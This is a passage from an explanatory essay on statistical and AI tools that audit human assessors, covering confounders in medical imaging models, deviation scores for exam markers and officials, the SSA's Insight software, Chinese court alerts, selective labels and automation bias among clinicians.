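Another approach is to generate a new version of an image in which only one feature differs and see whether the model's prediction changes. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this without guessing the feature in advance. They first trained a classifier and continued only if its AUC was above roughly 0.8. They then trained a generator to reproduce the images while preserving the classifier's predictions. They turned each of the generator's internal settings up and down and kept those that most often changed the classifier's probability by more than 0.15.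 Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the altered images and discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

The team applied this to eight tasks and recovered several known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It also found that thicker eyeliner made one model more likely to predict low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex and age. A heat map would have highlighted the area around the eye and looked reasonable, because pale tissue there is a real sign of anaemia.

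The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected predictions of disease, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The panel attributed this to portable machines, which staff often use for the sickest patients and which produce images that vary more in exposure.

Some of the generated images looked unrealistic. In other cases, the experts could see a difference but could not describe or explain it. The method works best on standardised images, and it shows only what changes the model's prediction, not what causes the disease. A generator may also change several features at once, because features that occur together in the training images can change together in the generated ones.

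### Naming the features that predict judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used generated faces to investigate a decision pattern. They wanted to know what predicted whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the pixels of the defendant's mug shot alone. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in decisions.
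2. They checked whether the network had only found something familiar. Demographic traits such as race, and facial features known from psychology, did not fully explain its predictions. Behavioural experiments also counted against the idea that people already knew the answer intuitively.
3. They generated artificial faces and altered them to raise or lower the predicted risk of detention.
4. They showed these faces to people outside the project and asked what was different. More than 30% now named "well groomed", according to Bocconi University. The procedure also produced a second feature, "heavy-faced".
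5. They tested both features against the judges' actual decisions. Each was correlated with detention even after they accounted for the known demographic and psychological factors.

"Predictable variation" is the part of the differences between judges' decisions that a model can predict from the available data. Half of the predictable variation is less than half of all the differences, because judges' decisions also vary for reasons that no record contains.

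The fourth step produces only a hypothesis, and most participants did not name grooming, so the name's credibility depends on the fifth step. Even then, a correlation does not show that judges respond to grooming itself, which may be associated with poverty, illness or the circumstances of the arrest, or that the two names cover everything the network uses. But a court can discuss grooming, train its judges to disregard it and measure whether its influence declines, none of which it could do with a score calculated from pixels.

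### Race in X-rays after correction

Since Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can predict race from X-rays, several researchers have looked for the explanation in how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) that Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identified technical settings such as the view position as major contributors. Staff normally X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, using a portable machine. If one group is more often bedridden when X-rayed, the view helps to predict race.

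Lang and colleagues found three features that influenced a model's prediction of Black race: more conspicuous bones, a smaller upper lung volume and a lower collarbone. Their panel considered the last two likely confounders. A high collarbone is typical of bedside images, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these images because they are more often in hospital. The model instead associated a low collarbone with Black patients, possibly because its training data contained relatively more White patients among the bedside images. In that case, the pattern reflected that dataset.

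Burns and colleagues (2023) found that race can also be predicted from the brightness of a chest X-ray's pixels alone. They discarded all the structure in the images and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This helps to explain why race can still be predicted from cropped images, but it does not show where the signal comes from, since shades of grey depend on the patient's body as well as on the machine.

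*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. The paper compares X-rays that a classifier had assigned to White or Asian patients with more than 95% confidence, and describes the differences in words. Such a comparison can suggest confounders but cannot show how well the classifier would perform without them.

Sutariya and Petersen tested how well race could still be predicted after some corrections. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Drop the shortcuts* that such random alterations make race harder to detect. Sutariya and Petersen then ran the same kind of test as Banerjee and colleagues, predicting race from a frozen disease network. They repeated it with everything outside the lungs masked, and again with the image cropped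 to a rectangle around the lungs.

| Images | Race AUC, same dataset | Race AUC, outside dataset | Diagnosis AUC, same dataset | Diagnosis AUC, outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Lungs masked out from the rest | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Even without masking or cropping, the race AUC was far below the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues got from a frozen disease network. The corrections may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different training sets, and Sutariya and Petersen balanced diseases across racial groups in their test set. Their frontal images still included both bedside and standing X-rays, so the view may account for part of the remaining race signal.

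Cropping reduced the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on the outside dataset, but the difference rose slightly on the original dataset, from 0.033 to 0.035. The paper's claim that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcuts therefore rests on a modest improvement in one of two tests.

Work on mammograms suggests how a network can pick up information about race without being trained to find it. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a model trained to predict race from mammograms. Networks trained to measure breast density gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 for race, whether or not their training data included racial variation. A network cannot learn to exploit racial differences absent from its training data, so the information must have come with features useful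 for measuring density.

Some evidence suggests that diagnostic models use this information. MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that were best at predicting demographic traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. However, Sutariya and Petersen note that gaps between racial groups tend to disappear in analyses that account for age, sex and disease. How hospitals take X-rays probably explains a substantial part of the original finding, but nobody has yet fully explained the rest.

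### When nobody can explain the pattern

If nobody can explain why a model predicts well, an organisation can drop it, restrict its use, or rely on its measured accuracy alone.

Poudel and Veksler would drop any model whose attention maps fail a check against the anatomy, no matter how accurate it is. This is most justified when the model might systematically fail one group and nobody has the data to find out. But a single LIME map is too unreliable to justify dropping a model, and rejecting every unexplained pattern would also discard real ones. When a network first identified sex from retinal photographs, nobody could explain how, but a few years later researchers were teaching people some of the features.

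Restricting a model means using it only where it has passed its tests. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the study of diagnostic gaps, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Lang and colleagues suggest that developers could train separate models for bedside and standing X-rays. An organisation can also restrict what a flag leads to, for example by letting it prompt an ultrasound but not a diagnosis. These limits help with shortcuts, though that may change when the hospital replaces its scanner. They help less with proxies, because local data also contain local inequalities.

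The argument for relying on accuracy is that a good prospective test is more dependable than any explanation tool. If a model finds cancers that radiologists miss, and later biopsies confirm them in every group of patients, the lack of an explanation gives a patient little reason to refuse its help. However, this works only if the correct answer does not depend on earlier assessors' judgments. For marks, benefit decisions and pretrial detention, the training data usually consist of earlier human decisions. A model that favoured well-groomed defendants could predict judges' detention decisions very accurately, but its accuracy would show how closely it had copied the judges, not whether they were right. For decisions like these, an unexplained pattern can justify asking for a fresh assessment, but not changing the result.

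## Detecting deviations in assessors' own past decisions

Software can compare assessors even without an independent record of the right answer, but what it finds depends on which past decisions make up the reference pattern. An organisation can compare an assessor with her own history, as in the AI Act's example of checking whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading. This detects a change in her marking, but it won't flag a teacher who has always been too harsh. Comparing her with her colleagues would reveal the harshness, unless they are equally harsh. Seeding, which compares her marks with those of senior examiners, can expose an error that ordinary examiners share, provided the senior examiners don't share it too.

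### The calculation

A comparison with colleagues usually takes five steps:

1. Train a model on past decisions to predict the decision from the features of the case, such as the text of an answer or the candidate's marks on other papers.
2. Subtract the predicted decision from the actual one. The difference is called the residual.
3. Average the residuals of each assessor. A negative average means that she gives lower marks than the model predicts.
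4. Divide this average by its standard error, which shows how far chance alone would typically move it.
5. Flag every assessor whose result is beyond a chosen threshold in either direction.

deviation score = average residual ÷ (standard deviation of residuals ÷ √number of cases)

Suppose an exam board has 400 markers, and 20 of them are 3 marks too severe or too lenient. Each marks 64 scripts, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 8 marks because the model predicts imperfectly and all markers are a little inconsistent. Each marker's average residual has a standard error of 8 ÷ √64, or 1 mark. This average varies around 0 for a sound marker and around 3 or −3 for a deviating one.

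With a threshold of 2, the software flags about 84% of the 20 deviating markers and 4.6% of the 380 sound ones. That is about 17 markers from each group, so half of the flags are false alarms. With a threshold of 3, it flags about 10 deviating markers and one sound marker.

Detection becomes more accurate as markers complete more scripts. After 16 scripts each, the standard error is 2 marks, and a threshold of 2 standard errors finds about 6 of the 20 deviating markers while flagging about 17 sound ones. After 256 scripts, a threshold of 3 finds nearly all 20 and flags only about one sound marker. But a board that waits that long has more marking to redo. If it tests repeatedly instead, sound markers have more chances to be flagged. Testing four separate batches of 64 scripts at a threshold of 2 would flag about 65 of the 380 sound markers at least once.

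The calculation also assumes that the residuals are independent, so it matters how the board distributes the scripts. Suppose each marker gets all her scripts from one school, and residuals within a school have a correlation of just 0.05. The true standard error is then about 2 marks instead of 1, and software that assumes 1 will flag roughly 120 sound markers at a threshold of 2. Random allocation prevents this and also stops the model from attributing a marker's severity to the school whose scripts she always marks.

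### What each error costs

If the board has a second examiner re-mark every script from a flagged marker, the example gives these figures:

| Threshold | Deviating markers flagged | Sound markers flagged | Scripts to re-mark | Scripts from missed deviating markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 2,176 | 192 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 5 | 1,216 | 384 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 704 | 640 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 means re-marking 1,472 more scripts, of which 448 come from deviating markers. If grade boundaries are 10 marks apart, a 3-mark error changes about three grades in ten, or roughly 134 of those 448. The board would re-mark about 11 scripts for each grade affected by a marker's severity or leniency. That seems reasonable for an exam that decides whether someone can go to college, though the board also has to find examiners to do the work in a few weeks.

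Students can receive the wrong grades when the software misses deviating markers. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) reported research suggesting that many thousands of children could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. Checking each marker's average deviation would find only the differences caused by consistent severity or leniency, because a marker who is 8 marks too high on one script and 8 too low on the next has an average deviation of zero.

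The harm a false alarm does depends on how the board responds to the flag. Re-marking wastes time but should leave the marks on a sound marker's scripts roughly unchanged. Scaling takes less work but is riskier. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes it as adding or subtracting marks to bring a highly consistent examiner into line with the senior examiner. Suppose the board instead scaled each flagged marker by her average residual, without involving the senior examiner. At a threshold of 2, the sound markers among those flagged would appear to deviate by about 2.4 marks on average, purely by chance, so scaling would add an error of that size to scripts that had none. Measured in marks, this harm would be about as large as the benefit of correcting the 17 deviating markers.

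Scaling can go wrong even for a marker who really is severe. *Quality control of examination marking* (Bell, Bramley, Claessen and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a marker who fails to credit some correct alternative answers. Adding marks to all her scripts would also raise the marks of candidates who never gave those answers. She needs to learn which answers she is missing, and the affected answers need re-marking.

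### Severity that changes over time

Researchers who study marking often use a more elaborate method, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each candidate's ability, each question's difficulty and each marker's severity together. It can therefore distinguish a harsh marker from one who happened to receive weak scripts. But *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models typically assume a marker's severity is constant and unaffected by marking order. The Canvas records described earlier, in which work graded later received lower scores, suggest that this assumption is often false.

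The simple average has the same weakness. Suppose a marker is 3 marks too lenient on her first 32 scripts and 3 marks too severe on the other 32. Her average residual is about zero, so the software does not flag her, although every script is off by 3 marks. Comparing the two halves reveals a difference of 6 marks, with a standard error of 2. A steady drift from 3 marks too lenient to 3 too severe would be harder to find, because the halves would differ by only 3 marks, or 1.5 standard errors.

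Severity also depends on the question. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of reviewers who grade AI agents, found that reviewers differed in severity when judging matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether a video had frozen. A reviewer could also be strict on the graded questions and lenient on the one that decides whether the agent fails outright. A single average per assessor could hide both errors.

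None of these comparisons can detect a drift that all markers share. If all 400 markers become 2 marks harsher than last year, a model trained on this year's marks will flag nobody. A model trained on last year's marks will predict higher marks than the markers gave, but the board cannot tell from that whether the markers have changed or the students have done worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* has the same problem and assumes that the reviewers did not drift together. An exam board can test this assumption by mixing some of last year's scripts, without their old marks, into this year's marking.

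### When the deviating assessor is right

A deviation score measures consistency with the reference pattern, and in some subjects there is no single correct mark. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* says that expert examiners can award "different - but equally legitimate marks" for the same answer, while other questions have one right mark. A large deviation on a question about the parts of a cell probably means that someone made a mistake, but on a history essay it may only mean that two examiners value different things.

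Sometimes the case is unusual and the assessor has handled it well. For example, eight of a marker's 64 scripts might come from students whose teacher taught a valid method that the model has rarely seen. If the model predicts 20 marks too few for each of these scripts and the marker gives them the marks they deserve, her average difference from the model's predictions rises by 2.5 marks, which is enough to flag her at a threshold of 2. A reviewer can clear her in an hour by reading the eight scripts, but can't tell from the score alone whether she is lenient.

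The most serious problem is a biased reference pattern. Suppose benefit officers have for years granted 60% of claims from one district and 45% from another, although the claims were equally strong. A new officer grants 60% in both. Out of 100 claims from the second district, she grants 60, while the model predicts 45. The standard error is about 5 claims, so her deviation score is 3, compared with 0 for a colleague who repeats the old pattern, and the software flags her as lenient.

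Removing the district from the data would not solve this. The model would then predict that officers grant 52.5% of claims in every district. If the new officer decides 100 claims from each district, she grants 120 where the model predicts 105, and her score is still about 2.1. Her colleague grants 60 in one district and 45 in the other, which matches the predicted total exactly. Software that averages over all of an officer's cases can therefore flag the fair officer and pass the biased one, even when its data do not include the district.

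Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, lists bias learned from human marking as a risk for every type of system trained or fine-tuned on marked answers. She also notes that agreement with human marks does not by itself show that a system's marks are valid. The same applies to a system that only checks human markers.

To find out whether a reference pattern is biased, an organisation needs decisions made independently of it. It could have experienced assessors decide a random sample of old cases again without seeing the original results, then compare the new decisions across districts or groups. This costs money, and these assessors may share some of the original assessors' habits. But it is the only check described so far that could show the new officer was right.

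### When corrections become training data

Most organisations will want to retrain the model as exams and rules change. If the new training data include decisions that supervisors corrected because of a flag, the model learns from its own earlier output.

The board could use software that flags individual marks instead of markers. The software would flag any mark more than two standard deviations from the prediction, a supervisor would replace that mark with the predicted one, and the board would retrain the model each year on the corrected marks. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 8 marks in the first year, the software flags 4.6% of marks. The corrections remove the largest residuals, so the standard deviation in the new training data falls to 6.9 marks and the threshold falls from 16 marks to about 14. If everyone marks as before, the software flags 8.6% of marks in the second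 year, about 12% in the third and 15% in the fourth.

The loop also preserves old errors. Suppose a type of answer deserves 6 marks but examiners have always given it 4, and one year a fifth of them start giving it 6. Retraining on their original marks would raise the predicted mark to 4.4. But if the software flags 90% of the higher marks and supervisors change them back to 4, only 2% of the marks used for retraining are 6s, and the prediction rises only to 4.04. The supervisors will also have taught examiners who correctly gave 6 that their mark was wrong.

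As this loop continues, final marks agree more closely with the model, which managers could easily take for success. Williamson mentions the risk that AI will narrow what an exam measures or make the exam stagnate, and this loop is one way that could happen. An organisation can avoid the worst effects by storing each original decision made before the flag. Corrections should enter the training data only when a reviewer has decided the case afresh, without seeing the prediction. Storing original decisions is not a perfect remedy, because assessors who know what triggers a flag may start deciding in ways that avoid one.

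### Monitoring exam markers in England

In summer 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million scripts and exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts, according to Ofqual's report on that year's exams. That averages about 230 scripts per contract, which is enough for the calculation to work well by the end of the session, but in the first days examiners have marked too few.

The main check on screen-based marking is still seeding, which needs no model of past decisions. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that seeds appear at random among the real answers and that examiners do not know which answers are seeds. An examiner whose mark for a seed is very different from the expected mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before she continues, and the board may correct her earlier marks. She therefore learns of the problem during the marking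 period, after submitting some marks but before students get their results.

Exam boards call the senior examiners' mark for a seed "definitive". *Marking consistency metrics* used these marks to track marking consistency in England from 2013 to 2017 and found that it had neither improved nor deteriorated. The result gives no sign that monitoring made marking steadily more consistent over those years, though marking might have been worse without seeding.

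Bell and colleagues proposed something closer to the algorithm above. Their "means model" compares the marks that different markers give to each question during marking, so that supervisors know whose work to check first. They wanted a method simple enough to run repeatedly on large datasets and to explain to people with no statistical training. They described a flag as suggesting, but not proving, that a marker is at fault.

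The model was tested on simulated marks for 3,200 candidates, based on a real GCSE paper in Leisure and Tourism. The simulated markers were lenient or severe by up to 0.4 logits, a unit based on the logarithm of odds. If a candidate had an even chance of gaining a mark, the most severe marker would reduce that chance to about 40%. The Rasch model ranked all the markers correctly by severity. The means model made only a few small mistakes near the middle of the ranking, where they matter least. In another simulation, each of twelve markers was too severe or too lenient on a single question, and both methods clearly identified the right marker each time.

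These results show that the calculations work when markers make exactly the errors the researchers simulated. Real markers get tired, misread the mark scheme halfway through or receive an unusual batch, but the simulations included none of these problems. Bell and colleagues said they were still working on a test with real data.

Scharaschkin (2024), in *The role of AI in educational assessment*, explains how AQA's more recent system predicts marks. Software first turns the handwriting into text, and a language model that AQA has adapted to the question then predicts the mark and gives a confidence value. According to his slides, every prediction on questions worth three or four marks was within one mark of the senior examiner's mark, as were at least 80% of predictions on six-mark questions.

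If one prediction in five is wrong by one mark and the rest are exact, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.45 marks. Over 400 answers to one question, the standard error is about 0.02 marks, so a threshold of 2 standard errors would flag an examiner who is on average less than a twentieth of a mark too severe. Ordinary examiners vary more than this comparison with senior ones suggests, but a board would still need a second rule that ignores differences too small to affect anyone's grade. It would also need to check that the difference isn't the model's error. A model that misreads untidy handwriting could make the examiner who gets those scripts look lenient.

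AQA wanted to use the results to direct senior examiners to problems during live marking. Before its 2024 trial, the board told Tes that it did not yet know whether the approach was robust. In January 2026, Ofqual said that any case for using AI in marking needs evidence from the specific context. The available results measure how well a model predicts marks. They don't show whether its flags help senior examiners find more bad marking than seeding does, or whether students end up with more accurate grades.

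### Insight at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) decides who receives disability benefits. If it refuses a claim, the claimant can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision. Staff on the appeals side developed Insight, a program that analyses the text of these decisions and flags possible errors.

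*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes Insight as software that looks for breaches of agency policy and contradictions within a decision. Insight is sometimes mentioned alongside deviation detectors, but it does not compare a judge with past decisions. Its flags are much easier to check than a deviation score because a reader can open the policy through a link and compare it with the paragraph in question. Insight therefore mostly finds things that people have overlooked.

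Decision writers in the hearing offices can run Insight on a draft and see its flags before the judge issues the decision. At the appeals level, analysts run it on issued decisions before recommending whether to uphold them or send them back. The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight in its inventory of AI systems as a tool that lets staff at both levels fix problems before a case moves on.

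The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could choose to use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for those who did not, and finished 4.7 days sooner on average. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of cases from analysts who used Insight for further work, and 21.5% of cases from those who did not. A second study of two of the flags found them correct more than 86% of the time.

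The difference in returned cases is large, but the analysts decided when to use Insight. More careful analysts may have been more eager to try it, or analysts may have used it on cases that suited it. The agency could have separated Insight's effect from these influences by giving it to a random half of the analysts first. The second study shows that these two flags were usually right, but not how many errors Insight missed. One respondent to the inspector general's survey had found legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged.

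The survey went to 633 employees, of whom 302 replied and 274 had used the program. About 80% of the users said its descriptions of errors were accurate, and 74% found the flags useful. These ratings are decent, although more than half of the employees surveyed did not reply. The inspector general was more concerned that the office responsible for disability policy had never reviewed the flags. If the program interpreted a rule incorrectly, it would spread that error to every hearing office in the country.

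The evidence from the hearing offices was much weaker. They made Insight compulsory for drafts of fully favourable decisions, mainly to reduce the number of cases the Appeals Council sent back. They counted how often staff used the program and which flags it raised, but did not compare drafts written with and without it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General could not determine whether Insight had improved decisions or reduced the number sent back. In a later audit of the wider reform plan that included Insight, the office also could not determine whether the plan had caused the fall in the hearing backlog between 2016 and 2022.

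The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) set out to identify factors that might explain why some judges grant far more claims than others. Unlike deviation scores, raw allowance rates aren't compared with a prediction based on each judge's cases, so a judge with a high rate may be generous or may hear stronger claims.

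### Warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further than the exam boards or the SSA, because their software compares a judge's decision directly with other judges' rulings. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many local courts were developing systems that show judges similar cases from a national database. Some had also tried to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differ significantly from those in similar cases.

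*Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026), a University of Cologne blog post based on fieldwork and documents, reports that in some courts judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and an alert appears when a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also suggest a correction. The judge therefore sees the alert while she is still writing, whereas an English examiner has already given the mark by the time it is flagged. One provincial High Court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

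The alerts depend on which cases count as similar, and the blog post reports that internal court authorities often decide this instead of the law. If the software matches thefts only by the sum stolen, it will treat a lighter sentence for a thief who has repaid the victim as a deviation, although the judge has a good reason for it. If the comparison also includes administrative guidelines, a judge may get a warning for departing from what the administration wants, even if other judges have ruled as she has.

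The published claims about results concern efficiency. The Supreme People's Court said AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The court's own figure covers the whole system and doesn't measure how often the alerts are right or how many judges change a draft because of one. Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, reports that Liu Guixiang, a judge of the same court, said in September 2025 that AI only assists and that people must make the final decision. Liu also warned of bias and a lack of transparency. To evaluate the alerts, the courts would have to record each draft from before the alert and have independent judges compare it with the final judgment, because counting how many judgments match earlier ones would only show that the alerts produce conformity.

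### Outcomes that nobody sees

An exam board can have a script marked again, but in many other assessments the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for the cases that assessors selected.

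Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applications and 630 of the borrowers repay. The bank knows that 90% of its approved borrowers were good risks, but not how many of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. The share of good risks among all applicants could be anywhere from 63%, if none of the 300 would have repaid, to 93%, if all of them would have. Data on the 700 loans cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the rejected applicants.

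Wrongful refusals are slightly easier to detect in disability claims than in lending, because claimants can appeal. But many don't, and those who do may differ from the rest. An appeal also produces another judgement, which is less conclusive than a repaid loan. Claimants who win have no reason to appeal, so the SSA has to look for wrongly granted claims itself. According to the 2019 audit of Insight, the SSA reviewed 1.6% of favourable hearing decisions in 2014 and 2015 before paying. Agencies that look for mistakes mainly in the claims they grant will mainly find claims they should have refused, and a model trained on those corrections will become stricter.

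Assessors who deviate can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, the bank might assign applications at random and find that most loan officers approve 700 of every 1,000, of which 70 default. One officer approves 800 of every 1,000, and 88 default. If she approves everyone her colleagues would have approved, plus 100 more, those extra loans led to 18 defaults and 82 repayments. These results help the bank decide whether it is worthwhile to lend to applicants whom its other officers refuse.

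Software that looks for deviations would flag this officer long before her thousandth application. If her manager then told her to approve 70% like everyone else, the bank would lose its only evidence about the people it refuses. It could replace that evidence by approving a small random share of applications just below its usual standard and accepting some losses. A court can hardly release defendants at random to see who comes back, so differences between judges may be the best evidence of what detained defendants would have done if released.

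## How an output moves a decision that a person still makes

Suppose an examiner gives an essay 14 marks out of 20 and then sees that the software predicted 17. If she changes her mark to 17, the prediction may have led her back to a paragraph she had skimmed, she may have reasoned that the software is usually right, or she may not have wanted to explain her disagreement to a supervisor. The final mark is the same in each case, but only in the first does she change it because of something she found in the essay.

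Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy justifies. People who follow a wrong output commit an error of commission, and people who miss something because the system did not flag it commit an error of omission. Agreement with the system is not enough to show automation bias, since the output may deserve that reliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and warns that it is hard to prove because for many decisions it may be impossible to identify the unbiased, true outcome.

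### Helpful and harmful switches

The switch rate is how often people change a decision after seeing an output that disagrees with it. A switch is helpful if it replaces a wrong decision with a right one, and harmful if it does the reverse. The overall rate measures how much the output influences decisions, but not whether it improves them.

In the earlier example of 10,000 marked scripts, the software flagged 670 marks, and 180 of those flags were correct. Suppose one reviewer changes 40% of the flagged marks, following correct and incorrect flags equally often. She corrects 72 wrong marks but introduces errors into 196 that were right. A second reviewer also changes 40%, following 90% of the correct flags and only about 22% of the incorrect ones. She corrects 162 marks and introduces errors into 106. Their switch rates are the same, but only the second reviewer improves the results overall,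 while the first makes them worse.

Switching does more good than harm if:

switch rate for correct flags ÷ switch rate for incorrect flags > number of incorrect flags ÷ number of correct flags

Here the right-hand side is 490 ÷ 180, or about 2.7. A reviewer who can check what triggered a flag may well reach that ratio. If she can't perceive the trigger and has no other information about the case, her ratio will be about 1.

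### Five routes to the same switch

| Route | How it works | What it predicts | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The output pulls her own estimate towards it | A more distant prediction moves her mark further, even if she knows the prediction is uninformative | Show different predictions for the same script, including some labelled as random |
| Attention | She looks mainly where the output points | She misses visible errors that have no flag | Leave known errors unflagged and track her gaze |
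| Default | Accepting the output takes less work than rejecting it | She agrees less often when both choices take equal effort | Vary only the effort |
| Responsibility | She expects less blame if she follows the output | She agrees more often when others can see that she overruled it | Vary only who sees her decision |
| Stereotype | She follows the output when it fits her expectations of a group | The same output changes more decisions about some groups | Vary only the apparent group |

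An output can also change a decision because it is good evidence, so the test for anchoring needs predictions that the assessor knows are random. If those predictions also change her mark, she is doing more than learning from a reliable source.

### Anchoring

Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

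An examiner who moves from 14 to 15.5 after seeing a prediction of 17 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the prediction, and 1 means she adopted it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI predictions affected the estimates of 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

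The average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. The team also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Despite the lower average error, slightly more of these switches were harmful (38) than helpful (29), though the difference could easily be chance.

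Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. But experts can make a harmful switch only when they were right at first and the AI is wrong. They must have switched in more than 7% of those cases, and possibly in far more. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the 6% to 11% range they cite from other medical fields.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction, so for the same first estimate, a prediction 20 points higher went with a final estimate about 9 points higher. They interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect.

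The experiment cannot show how much the AI's prediction influenced the second estimate. Experts who never looked at the prediction might have produced similar weights, because the first estimate, the prediction and the second estimate all contain information about the true percentage. If the expert and the AI were about equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, both weights would be close to 0.5 even if the expert had ignored the AI. But people probably repeat some of their own errors on the same image, and if so, a weight of 0.44 does suggest influence. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much.

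The results for time pressure have the same weakness. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the experts' first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But unaided estimates were also less accurate under time pressure, which would reduce their weight anyway. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, which the paper describes as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and such varied errors, the gap could be due to chance.

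### Attention

Attention is easier to study in mammography, because the software marks specific areas and researchers can record where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that, in a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, reports that accuracy also improved, with a higher mean AUC when radiologists had AI support. Looking less at the rest of an image is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as the system rarely misses anything there.

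*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined how an AI system's errors affect readers' decisions. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly flagged. For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

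The readers could see many of these cancers, because they had found them six weeks earlier. When they read them with AI, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why they lost almost half their sensitivity, though an average over the whole image does not show whether they stopped looking at the tumour itself. They may also have looked at the tumour and been reassured because the AI had not flagged it.

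Readers unexpectedly made fewer wrong recalls when the AI marked false alarms. Their specificity in those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI and only two did with it, although the system displayed three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, so a reader who was already worried about the same spot may have found the low score reassuring. That would be anchoring that moved readers toward the correct decision.

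A simpler possible explanation for both results is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Their results for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help distinguish these explanations, because a general reluctance to recall should reduce their sensitivity for those cancers too.

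Another way to separate attention from trust is to ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents could revise their ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. People often misreport their own reasons, but a colleague can at least check the image to confirm that an overlooked finding is there.

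### Defaults and responsibility

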